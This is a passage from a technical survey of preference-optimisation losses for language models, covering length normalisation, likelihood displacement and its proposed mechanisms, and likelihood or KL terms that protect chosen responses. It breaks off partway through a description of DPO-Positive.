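$$\beta \log Z(x) \left(\frac{1}{|y^+|} - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\right)$$

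This is zero only if the responses have equal length or Z(x) is 1. Length-normalised DPO drops the term anyway. Its loss may work well in practice, but minimising it no longer leads to the policy that solves the original RLHF problem.

A correct ranking by averages is also a poor guide to how often the policy writes a given text. With α = 1, A scores 0.3 higher than B, yet the policy is e³³ times as likely to write B word for word. One can reply that the probability of an exact text is the wrong measure. There are far more possible 40-token responses than 10-token ones, so any single long response is improbable even if the policy usually writes long responses like it. Users see the effect of the total probability of many similar texts, which neither the summed nor the average log-probability of one text measures.

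### Padding and early stopping

With α = 0, an extra token can never raise the score, but with α = 1 it can if its log-probability is above the average so far. For example, appending a stock closing passage of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.95, raises B's average from −1.5 to −0.41, well above C's −0.9, without adding any useful content.

Beam search with normalised scores shows a similar effect. In SLiC's decoding test, length normalisation improved the SFT model's ROUGE but more than tripled the share of summaries with an immediately repeated phrase, on both CNN/DailyMail and Reddit posts. Repeated text is very predictable, so it easily raises the average log-probability. After SLiC training, the share was much lower with or without normalisation.

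In preference training the texts in a pair are fixed, so the policy can't pad them during an update, but it may learn a general habit of padding from them. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) are concerned with the opposite habit, cutting responses short. They conjecture that, for some coherent responses, the average uncertainty per token falls as the response gets longer. In support, they show that the average negative log-probability of responses in the UltraFeedback preference dataset declines with length under the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If the conjecture holds, a short version of a rejected response has a lower average log-probability than a long one, so a policy could reduce the loss by cutting rejected responses short without learning what is wrong with them.

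Since rejected texts have a fixed length, this shortcut has to use the end-of-sequence token, which ends a response. At each position inside a rejected response, the policy can move probability from the actual next token to the end-of-sequence token. If every next token loses 10% of its probability, the response's average log-probability falls by about 0.105. The policy has then learned to stop early in similar contexts, which may include some where it should give a good, full answer.

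The evidence for this shortcut is indirect. The plot compares different responses, so its trend with length doesn't establish that lengthening a given response would lower its uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues also find that SimPO's answers are shorter than REFA's, which fits the conjecture but has other possible explanations.

Their remedy is a penalty on the end-of-sequence token itself:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda \sum_{y} P(\text{end at } |y|) \cdot \max(0,\; L - |y|)$$

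The sum covers good and bad responses, λ is a small weight and L is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. For A, B and C, L is 40, so the penalty for stopping is zero for A, 30 units per unit of probability for B and 20 for C. B gets the largest penalty although it is better than C, because the penalty depends only on length. This is a real drawback on a dataset where some good answers should be short.

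Two variants control response length differently. One rewards a high end-of-sequence probability where the training responses end, which leads to shorter answers. The other sets a budget of b tokens, penalising the probability of ending before it and rewarding the probability of ending after it. In a test with b = 256 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average length moved towards 256 tokens as the weight on this term increased. The length-controlled win rate was best at a moderate weight and fell at higher weights.

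REFA's full loss contrasts whole sets of good and bad responses. On AlpacaEval 2, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.8% with Mistral Base, against 21.5% for SimPO, and 25.6% with Llama 3 Base, against 22.0%. Gupta and colleagues copied SimPO's figures from earlier work. REFA also trains on several responses per prompt where SimPO uses two, so we can't attribute these gains to the end-of-sequence penalty alone. A separate test on Mistral Base isolated the penalty and found that a moderate weight (λ = 0.00005) gave better win rates than none. Larger weights made the answers longer still without improving them.

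The best result, from Llama 3 8B Instruct after three rounds of sampling and training, is a win rate of 52.2% with length control and 60.3% without. The 8-point difference suggests that part of the raw win rate reflects the judge's bias toward long answers.

### Penalties and length-dependent margins

Length can also enter the loss without any division. Park, Rafailov and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). If each token costs κ, DPO's derivation goes through as before, and the loss becomes

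$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g - g_{\text{ref}}) + \kappa\,(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)$$

With β = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the penalty lowers the target margin by 3 when the chosen response is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one, and raises it by 3 when the chosen response is 30 tokens shorter. Training therefore puts more weight on pairs whose chosen response is the shorter one. Unlike length-normalised DPO, this version keeps whole-sequence probabilities, so Z(x) still cancels.

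R-DPO's measured benefit is small. In the results Gupta and colleagues collected, its length-controlled win rate is 2.3 points above DPO's on Mistral Base, 0.6 points below on Llama 3 Base, and less than a point above on the two Instruct models. SimPO's win rate is 3.6 to 4.8 points higher than R-DPO's on all four models, though SimPO differs from DPO in more than its treatment of length.

Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization (LMPO), the method of Li and colleagues, keeps SimPO's average log-probability and replaces the constant margin with one that depends on the policy:

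$$M = \big(1 - p(y^+)\big)\Big(1 - \big(p(y^+) - p(y^-)\big)^5\Big), \qquad p(y) = \exp\left(\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|} \cdot \frac{|y^+| + |y^-|}{2|y|}\right)$$

The loss standardises M with a running mean and standard deviation, multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from the scaled gap. In the worked example of A against C, the average length is 30, which gives p(A) = 0.41 and p(C) = 0.26. Their difference raised to the fifth power is about 0.00007, so M is almost equal to 1 − p(A). Even a difference of 0.5 would change M by only 3%. In practice the margin works mainly as a likelihood term on the chosen response, and the loss falls when that response becomes more probable.

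The length factor inside p divides by length a second time, so p effectively uses α = 2, scaled by the pair's average length. Without the factor, C would have the higher p, at 0.41 compared with 0.30 for A. A chosen response that is shorter than the rejected one gets a lower p and therefore a larger margin, which strengthens training on those pairs.

| Model | LMPO | Length | SimPO | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
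| Mistral 7B Base | 20.9% | 1,351 | 17.7% | 1,803 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 29.8% | 1,881 | 29.7% | 2,350 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 21.3% | 1,601 | 21.6% | 1,818 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.7% | 1,791 | 43.9% | 1,788 |

On AlpacaEval 2, LMPO produces shorter answers than SimPO on three of the models, with about the same length-controlled win rate except on Mistral Base, where it leads by 3.2 points. That lead depends on the retrained SimPO model, which scored 17.7%, whereas *SimPO* had reported 21.5%. LMPO's raw win rate is lower than SimPO's on three models and equal on the fourth. LMPO also does poorly on some other tasks, of which Li and colleagues single out grade-school mathematics.

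The ablation by Li and colleagues on Llama 3 Base raises doubts about the length factor. The full method had a 30.1% win rate on Arena-Hard, and its answers averaged 1,114 tokens. Without the length factor, the win rate was 27.9% and answers averaged 843 tokens. The 95% intervals of the two win rates overlap, and the factor, which was meant to control length, came with longer answers. Li and colleagues suspect that a tokeniser fault, which sometimes inserts a duplicate start token, inflated the length of the full method's answers. Until someone repeats the test without that fault, the simpler division by length has the better support.

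## Why the probability of good responses can fall

Target margins and length exponents both act on the gap between two responses' scores, so neither determines how probable the better response is. Its probability often falls during preference training, even as the gap widens and the loss decreases. People sometimes describe this as the model "forgetting" good text, which can mean three different things.

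### Three kinds of forgetting

After preference training, a policy can assign a lower per-token likelihood to gold responses, which is measured by the average log-probability of held-out gold texts. It can also assign a lower probability to the chosen responses in its training pairs, which is measured by comparing their log-probability before and after training. Finally, it can lose an ability that the preference data did not cover, such as writing code, which is measured with benchmarks.

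Each change can occur without the other two. A summariser that stops writing "click here", as BRIO did, assigns a lower likelihood to the 331 CNN/DailyMail gold summaries that contain the phrase, but it does not necessarily get worse at anything.

As an example of the second change, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, the chosen response is "It is Paris." and the rejected response is "It is Lyon." After training, the policy almost always answers "Paris." If "Paris." is also the gold response, its likelihood has risen and the policy still answers correctly, but the chosen response has become less probable.

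The third change can occur alone. For example, a policy trained only on chat replies can get worse at code while its chosen and gold replies become more probable.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the second change *likelihood displacement*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over training, even though the loss has also fallen. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

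### The loss depends only on differences

A pairwise loss allows displacement because lowering both scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The hinge example with candidates A, B and C ended with scores of −1.00, −1.25 and −1.35 and a loss of zero. If all three scores were 0.5 lower, the loss would still be zero, but the log-probability of A, which has 40 tokens, would be −60 instead of −40. It was −48 before training, so the policy would have become about 160,000 times less likely to write its best candidate. The listwise softmax has the same property, because shifting every score equally multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

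DPO's loss depends on the reference model only through the difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses. This difference is constant for each pair, so the reference model doesn't prevent the probability of the good response from falling. The table uses the pair from the section on margins, with β = 0.1.

| Policy | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap | DPO loss |
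|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference model) | −60 | −50 | −10 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −57 | −52 | −5 | 0.474 |
| Both down | −70 | −65 | −5 | 0.474 |
| Both up | −50 | −45 | −5 | 0.474 |

The last three policies have the same loss, although the chosen response is e¹³ (about 440,000) times more probable in the second row than in the third. The KL penalty in DPO's derivation covers every possible response, but the loss covers only those in the training pairs. If the pairs connected all possible responses to a prompt, the policy could not lower all their probabilities at once, since they add up to 1. With only two responses per prompt, the probability they lose can move to almost any other response.

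### How the two gradients interact

The invariance allows both probabilities to fall but doesn't explain why training would lower them. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the fall to an effect they call *gradient entanglement*. Let u be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and v the gradient of the rejected response's. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction u − v. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by

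$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx \eta\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \langle u, v\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx \eta\,\big(\langle u, v\rangle - \|v\|^2\big)$$

Here η combines the step size, the scale β and the sigmoid factor. The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ is large when the same parameter changes raise the probability of both responses. The probability of the chosen response rises if ⟨u, v⟩ is smaller than ‖u‖², and that of the rejected response falls if ⟨u, v⟩ is smaller than ‖v‖².

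Let u and v be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and suppose ‖u‖² = 4, ‖v‖² = 9 and ⟨u, v⟩ = 5. To first order, a small parameter update η(u − v) changes the chosen response's log-probability by (4 − 5)η = −η and the rejected one's by (5 − 9)η = −4η. Both responses become less probable, but the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 3η, so the loss improves. If the inner product were 3, the chosen response's log-probability would rise by η and the rejected one's would fall by 6η.

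The probability of the chosen response can fall only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. More precisely, the cosine of the angle between the gradients has to exceed ‖u‖/‖v‖, which is two thirds in the example. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often the larger one in practice. If the chosen gradient is much larger, both probabilities can rise. A rise in the rejected response's probability is a problem in safety training, where that response may be one the model should never write.

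Shared text is one source of a large inner product. Suppose two responses are identical except for one token in the middle. Before that token, the tokens and their contexts are the same, so the upward and downward pushes on their probabilities cancel. At the differing token, the probability of the chosen version rises. After it, the tokens are the same but their contexts differ slightly, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly.

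For example, the next shared token might have a probability of 0.9 in the chosen context and 0.8 in the rejected one. The push on a token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to one minus its probability. The chosen response pushes the logit up in proportion to 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down in proportion to 0.2. If the two contexts share all their parameters, the net push is downwards. Each additional shared token adds another small decrease, and together these can outweigh the increase at the token where the responses differ. The theorem behind this argument assumes that shared tokens are more probable in the chosen context.

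Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen response became more probable. When both responses continued with identical words, the chosen response became less probable, and a longer shared ending produced a larger fall. The gradients at the words "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those at the shared words were strongly aligned.

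The same analysis covers other losses by giving u and v different weights. A likelihood term on the chosen response adds to the weight of u. SimPO divides each gradient by the length of its response. If the rejected response in the example above were twice as long as the chosen one, its gradient would get half the weight of the chosen one's, and the probability of the chosen response would rise. If the chosen response were twice as long, its probability would fall more easily than under DPO.

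In runs with Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell under DPO, and their length-normalised averages fell under SimPO. The chosen responses became more probable under RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, which all include a likelihood term.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland proposed another mechanism, the *squeezing effect*, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). Pushing down an already unlikely response frees little probability but can still shift a lot of probability among the other responses, mostly towards the most likely one.

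It follows from the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so likely tokens get the largest boost. The table shows a choice among four tokens. The middle column shows the effect of a step of size 1 that only pushes the rejected token down, and the last column also includes an equal step that pushes the chosen token up.

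| Token | Before | Rejected pushed down | Chosen also pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80% | 61% |
| Second most likely | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| Chosen | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In the middle column, the rejected token loses less than one percentage point of probability, but the most likely token gains ten, mostly from the two tokens between them. The chosen token loses a third of its probability.

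The last column gives the main objection to explaining displacement by squeezing. Pushing the chosen token up lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, and pushing the rejected token down raises them by the same amount. Only the chosen and rejected logits end up changing, so the chosen token becomes more probable. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement can't occur in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, which has single-token responses and a fixed internal representation of the prompt.

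The two pushes cancel only when they act in the same context. In longer responses, the contexts differ after the first token where the chosen and rejected responses diverge, so the downward push on later rejected tokens has no matching upward push. Squeezing could therefore still contribute to displacement in real training.

Later work still uses the idea. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes both the joint fall in log-probabilities and an increase in repetitive text to squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. DPO reduces the gradient on these pairs because their loss is small, but often not by enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*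 (2026) keeps the fixed-representation setting and defends it by arguing that several effects found there also appear when real language models are fine-tuned.

### Displacement with a single token

Razin and colleagues found that the chosen response can lose probability even when it shares no text with the rejected response and the model trains on a single example. Each prompt was a question about whether the model would say a given statement, and each answer was one token long. After a short SFT phase, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps, and repeated this with up to ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

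| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Unrelated or opposite tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

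When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, probability moved mainly to other spellings of the chosen token, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some probability moved to tokens that meant the opposite of the chosen one.

The probability of a good response can fall because of how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the *hidden embedding*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector W, and its logit is the inner product of W and h. Training on a pair moves h in the direction W(chosen) − W(rejected), which raises the logit of any token whose vector points the same way.

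Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−2, 0.5) and "Yes" at (1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −0.5). Moving h by that amount changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2.25 and of "Yes" by +1. If the three tokens started at 60%, 20% and 20%, they end at 28%, 3% and 69%. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss, but the policy now usually answers "Yes".

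This example leaves out changes to the token vectors, which tend to raise the chosen token's probability. The analysis differs from Ren and Sutherland's by including the hidden embedding's movement. Measurements on the real models fit the geometry. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma 2B, the difference vector had a component of only 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of 3.14 at right angles to it.

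The table shows the largest drop within each run, and many of these drops were temporary. After 100 steps, the chosen token was more probable on average than before DPO in four of the six rows, including Gemma's "No" and Llama's "Sure". In the OLMo runs with "No" and "Never", "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points after five steps, but by step 100 other spellings of "no" had gained the most. The experiment shows that displacement can happen in the simplest possible case, but it is weak evidence that harmful displacement lasts.

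### A similarity score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES). The model reads the prompt with each response and produces a hidden embedding before every token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors for the chosen response and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

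CHES has the same form as the entanglement condition, under which the chosen response's probability falls when ⟨u, v⟩ − ‖u‖² is positive, but it replaces the gradients u and v with sums of hidden embeddings, which can be computed in one pass through the data. The full theory gives each pair of embeddings its own coefficient. CHES sets all of these coefficients to 1, although only about 69% were positive in the models and datasets tested.

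Despite this simplification, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability.

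The number of edits between the two responses did not predict falls in the probability of the good response, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign. Similar wording therefore matters less in ordinary data than the controlled experiments with near-identical responses might suggest.

High-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response. In Llama 3 8B, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response usually raises the score. Dividing each sum by its response's length reduces this bias.

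### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement can do practical harm by training two instruction-tuned models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers. If both responses were refusals or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs.

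| | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO on all pairs | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Change in chosen log-probability, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| Change in chosen log-probability, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Training only on correctly ranked refusals and compliant answers thus made the models comply more often. The refusal rates are for the training prompts, but they fell similarly on held-out prompts. The pairs resemble "No" against "Never", where both responses are refusals and training shifts probability towards compliance. Training on pairs of compliant answers also lowered refusal rates, so the problem is not specific to refusals.

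Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the drop returned when they kept more. Most of the retained pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop.

Even after filtering, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 46 in Gemma and 28 in Llama, while refusals became more common. The policy presumably worded its refusals differently from the chosen responses. So even a large fall in the chosen log-probability doesn't establish harm by itself.

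The experiment may overstate the danger of ordinary preference training. Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate at which training remained stable and a training set of only about 370 prompts, which the 5% filter cuts to about 18. When they instead used human-labelled responses from a range of models, always pairing a refusal with a compliant answer, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates did not drop.

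### When a fall is harmless

Many good responses differ from the chosen one only in wording, and users don't care which of them the policy writes. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there. SimPO's experiments support this, because moderate increases in the margin improved the win rate while the chosen responses became less likely.

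Rafailov and colleagues, in a 2024 sequel to their DPO paper, connected the decline to the SFT phase that comes before preference training. A standard inequality supports the idea that some decline is expected:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big) \le 0$$

Any change to the policy's probabilities lowers the average log-probability of text sampled from the reference model. Suppose the reference model generates two responses with probability 0.5 each, and training changes this to 0.8 and 0.2. The first log-probability rises by 0.47 and the second falls by 0.92, so the average falls by 0.22.

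If SFT has trained the reference model on the chosen responses, they may closely resemble samples from that model. In that case, their average log-probability should fall even in successful training. If both responses in each pair are samples from the reference model, the inequality is less informative, since the log-probability of the chosen responses can rise while that of the rejected ones falls by more, as in the example.

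SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also saw the probability of preferred responses fall in single-token runs on base models without SFT. In those runs, however, the probability of unrelated or opposite tokens rose notably only in Gemma 2B.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses may also have benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's gradient into a part that raises the probability of chosen responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The second part influenced behaviour on unfamiliar data late in training, and the paper suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than SFT. A method that removes this part to protect chosen responses could lose that advantage.

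The view that this fall is harmless is weakest for tasks with few correct answers. Several groups have found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Razin and colleagues regard this as catastrophic displacement, and argue that almost any displacement is harmful when only a few responses are correct. That is slightly overstated for written solutions, which can be worded in many ways and still reach the right answer, but a random change is still more likely to make a calculation wrong than to spoil a friendly reply.

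### Changing the loss to resist displacement

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

As a result, the loss changes when both log-probabilities shift by the same amount. If both fall by 50, with β = 0.1 and f = 0.95, the expression inside the sigmoid falls by 0.25 and the loss rises.

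In the example with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, setting f = 0.75 with the sigmoid factor unchanged makes the chosen response gain 0.25 instead of losing 1. The rejected response loses only 1.75 instead of 4, so the gap grows by 2 instead of 3. A smaller f protects the chosen response more but widens the gap more slowly.

Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off depends on the inner product of the two gradients. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, the inner product was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so reducing f would help the chosen response in those pairs. Reducing f would slow the growth of the gap in 81.7% of pairs.

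They recommend values of f close to 1, either fixed or changing linearly during training. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, they report that the method largely prevented displacement and could beat DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions graded by GPT-4. They also note how similar the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback can be, with one pair consisting of the same one-word answer twice.

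A more theoretical approach changes the penalty from which DPO is derived. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider penalties of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \phi(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here the function φ sets the penalty for moving a response's probability away from the reference model's, and φ(t) = t log t gives the KL penalty. DPO's loss provably also follows from a second objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the training data. The loss is therefore the same whether the objective keeps the whole policy near the reference model or leaves almost all possible responses unpenalised.

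The second objective favours displacement. Let t be a response's probability divided by its reference probability. The function t log t is zero at t = 1, falls to a minimum of −0.37 at t = 0.37, and returns to zero at t = 0. The penalty can't be negative when summed over all responses, but it can be when summed over only two. Cutting both to 37% of their reference probability therefore lowers the penalty and frees probability for responses outside the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, every training response, including the chosen one, has at most 37% of its reference probability at the optimum.

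This condition is easy to meet because the training data contain so few of the possible responses. But the theorem describes an optimum that a DPO run may not reach. A drop to 37% is a fall of only 1 in log-probability, so although the theorem allows falls of 48 or 59, as in the refusal experiment, it doesn't explain their size.

To resist displacement, φ must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. It must also become infinitely steep as t approaches zero, or the derivation of a DPO-like loss fails. Pipano and colleagues choose φ(t) = (log t)²/2, which meets both conditions. This gives SquaredPO, which is DPO with each response's β divided by its probability ratio t. If the chosen response's probability falls to half its reference value, its β doubles, which they interpret as stronger regularisation against a further fall.

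The formula suggests another reason SquaredPO might help. Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen response stays at its reference probability, and the rejected one falls to 5% of its own. DPO's loss is still 0.55, but SquaredPO's is 0.003, so training on this pair has almost stopped and can cause little further displacement.

However, SquaredPO does not directly penalise a fall in both responses' probabilities. If the chosen response falls from 100% to 50% of its reference probability and the rejected response falls from 50% to 25%, the loss falls from 0.63 to 0.51. The protection may therefore depend on training ending before the two probabilities have changed much. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries for four epochs and report less displacement than with DPO, greater resistance to over-optimisation and competitive benchmark scores.

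## Adding a likelihood term: which text, what form, what weight

A likelihood term makes the total loss depend on how probable a good response is. The designer chooses the text, the formula and the weight. A weight that suits one formula can be far too large for another.

### What the term fixes and what it leaves free

Write a for the log-probability of the chosen response and b for that of the rejected one. DPO with a likelihood term on the chosen response is then

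$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a - b - g_{\text{ref}})\big) - w\,a$$

If a and b both fall by t, the first part stays the same and the second rises by wt. The table adds the term to the four policies from the previous section, with β = 0.1.

| Policy | a | b | Loss, w = 0 | Loss, w = 0.01 | Loss, w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −60 | −50 | 0.693 | 1.293 | 3.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −57 | −52 | 0.474 | 1.044 | 3.324 |
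| Both down | −70 | −65 | 0.474 | 1.174 | 3.974 |
| Both up | −50 | −45 | 0.474 | 0.974 | 2.974 |

Any positive weight breaks the tie between the last three rows in favour of a higher a. But with w = 0.01, the policy that makes both responses less likely still has a lower loss than the starting policy. The wider gap lowers the loss by 0.219, while the drop in the chosen response's likelihood adds only 0.10. For this pair, w must exceed about 0.022 before the starting policy has the lower loss. A small weight therefore penalises displacement but does not rule it out.

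The likelihood term does not stop the rejected response from becoming less likely. It does not contain b, and the derivative of the loss with respect to b is positive everywhere, so lowering b always lowers the loss, though by less and less. If a stays at −60, the preference part of the loss is 0.693 at b = −50, 0.0067 at b = −100 and about 0.0000003 at b = −200.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose Bounded DPO to limit this fall directly. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, by default half the policy's probability and half the reference model's, which cannot drop below half the reference probability. With β = 0.1, lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore raise the expression inside the sigmoid by at most 0.069, and any further increase has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

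For a single pair, the chosen response provably keeps at least half its reference probability as long as the loss never rises during training. The guarantee is weaker for a real dataset, where the loss on one pair can rise while the average falls.

Cho and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient becomes unstable as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, with or without a likelihood term. This is true of the derivative with respect to that probability, but the derivative with respect to b never exceeds β, so the updates to the model's parameters need not explode.

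### Which text to protect

BRIO, SLiC, SLiC-HF and d-PM apply the likelihood term to the gold response, which in effect continues SFT alongside the ranking loss. This protects the policy's ability to write text like the dataset's. It protects the candidates' probabilities only indirectly, because they depend on the same parameters as the gold response's probability. With a plain-sum ranking loss, if A, B and C each became a million times less probable while the gold response's probability stayed the same, neither the ranking loss nor the likelihood term would change.

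A likelihood term on the gold response also trains the model on that response's faults. When a gold summary contains the stray phrase "click here", the likelihood term raises the probability of that phrase, while the ranking loss lowers the probability of candidates containing it. In BRIO the ranking loss had the stronger effect, probably partly because its weight was 100 times that of the likelihood term.

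RRHF applies its likelihood term to the candidate with the highest reward, so it needs no gold response. Yuan and colleagues point out that with only one response per prompt, the ranking loss disappears and RRHF reduces to SFT. The highest-reward candidate is often a sample from the model itself, in which case the term does not pull the policy towards an unfamiliar style. But if all the candidates are poor, the term trains the policy on a poor response. It also passes on the reward model's mistakes. If a response that ends in invented praise gets the highest reward, the policy learns to write that praise token by token.

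The likelihood term in CPO, ORPO and some versions of DPO raises the probability of the chosen response, which displacement lowers. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adds the same kind of term to a reward model's ranking loss, to help the model stay accurate on general preferences while it learns specialised ones.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives an example that shows the benefit of a likelihood term. A prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model writes them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The only training pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss is minimised whenever the second response has probability zero, however the rest is divided between the other two. The policy may therefore write the best response half the time and the worst one the other half. With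 a likelihood term on the chosen response, the only optimum is to write the best response every time.

Suppose instead that the only pair ranks the second response above the third. The same loss now drives the policy to write the second response every time, which lowers the average reward from the reference model's 0.675 to 0.5. This happens because the likelihood term trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, even though the preference label means only that this response beat the rejected one.

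This matters most for ORPO, which has no separate SFT phase, so the likelihood term also has to teach the model how to answer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p^{+} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p^{+}}{1-p^{+}} - \log \frac{p^{-}}{1-p^{-}}\right)$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses, and the weight λ is on the ranking part. Because ORPO compares odds, its ranking part does react to a joint fall. If the average log-probabilities are −0.9 and −1.2, the difference in log-odds is 0.46. If both fall by 1, it shrinks to 0.34 and the loss rises.

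For a pair in the wrong order, however, a fall in both probabilities lowers the loss, and for either order the effect fades as the probabilities get smaller. Most of the protection against such a fall therefore has to come from the likelihood term. The same is true of CPO, whose ranking term depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Most of these methods use cross-entropy, the ordinary SFT loss. A gold token that already has a probability of 0.8 still gets a gradient of magnitude 0.2 on its logit, so the term keeps raising the probability of the protected text above its level after SFT. Cross-entropy needs no second model, but it can overfit a small dataset.

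For SLiC, Zhao and colleagues also tried a KL divergence between the policy and the fine-tuned model at every token position of the gold response. The divergence starts at zero and grows whether the policy raises or lowers the gold token's probability. If the fine-tuned model gives the gold token 0.8 and the only other token 0.2, the divergence is 0.105 when the policy moves to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.037 when it moves to 0.9 and 0.1. This term preserves the fine-tuned model's predictions, including its errors, and requires that model's probabilities during training.

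The published formula contains only the gold token's part of the divergence, P log(P/P_ft), where P is the policy's probability for the token and P_ft is the fine-tuned model's. Minimising this part alone encourages the fall in probability that the term is supposed to prevent, as with the t log t penalty in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues describe the term as a distance between probability distributions, which requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so implementations should use the full sum.

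### A penalty that acts only below the reference model

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. It leaves the chosen response alone unless its probability falls below the reference model's. In the notation used here, the loss is

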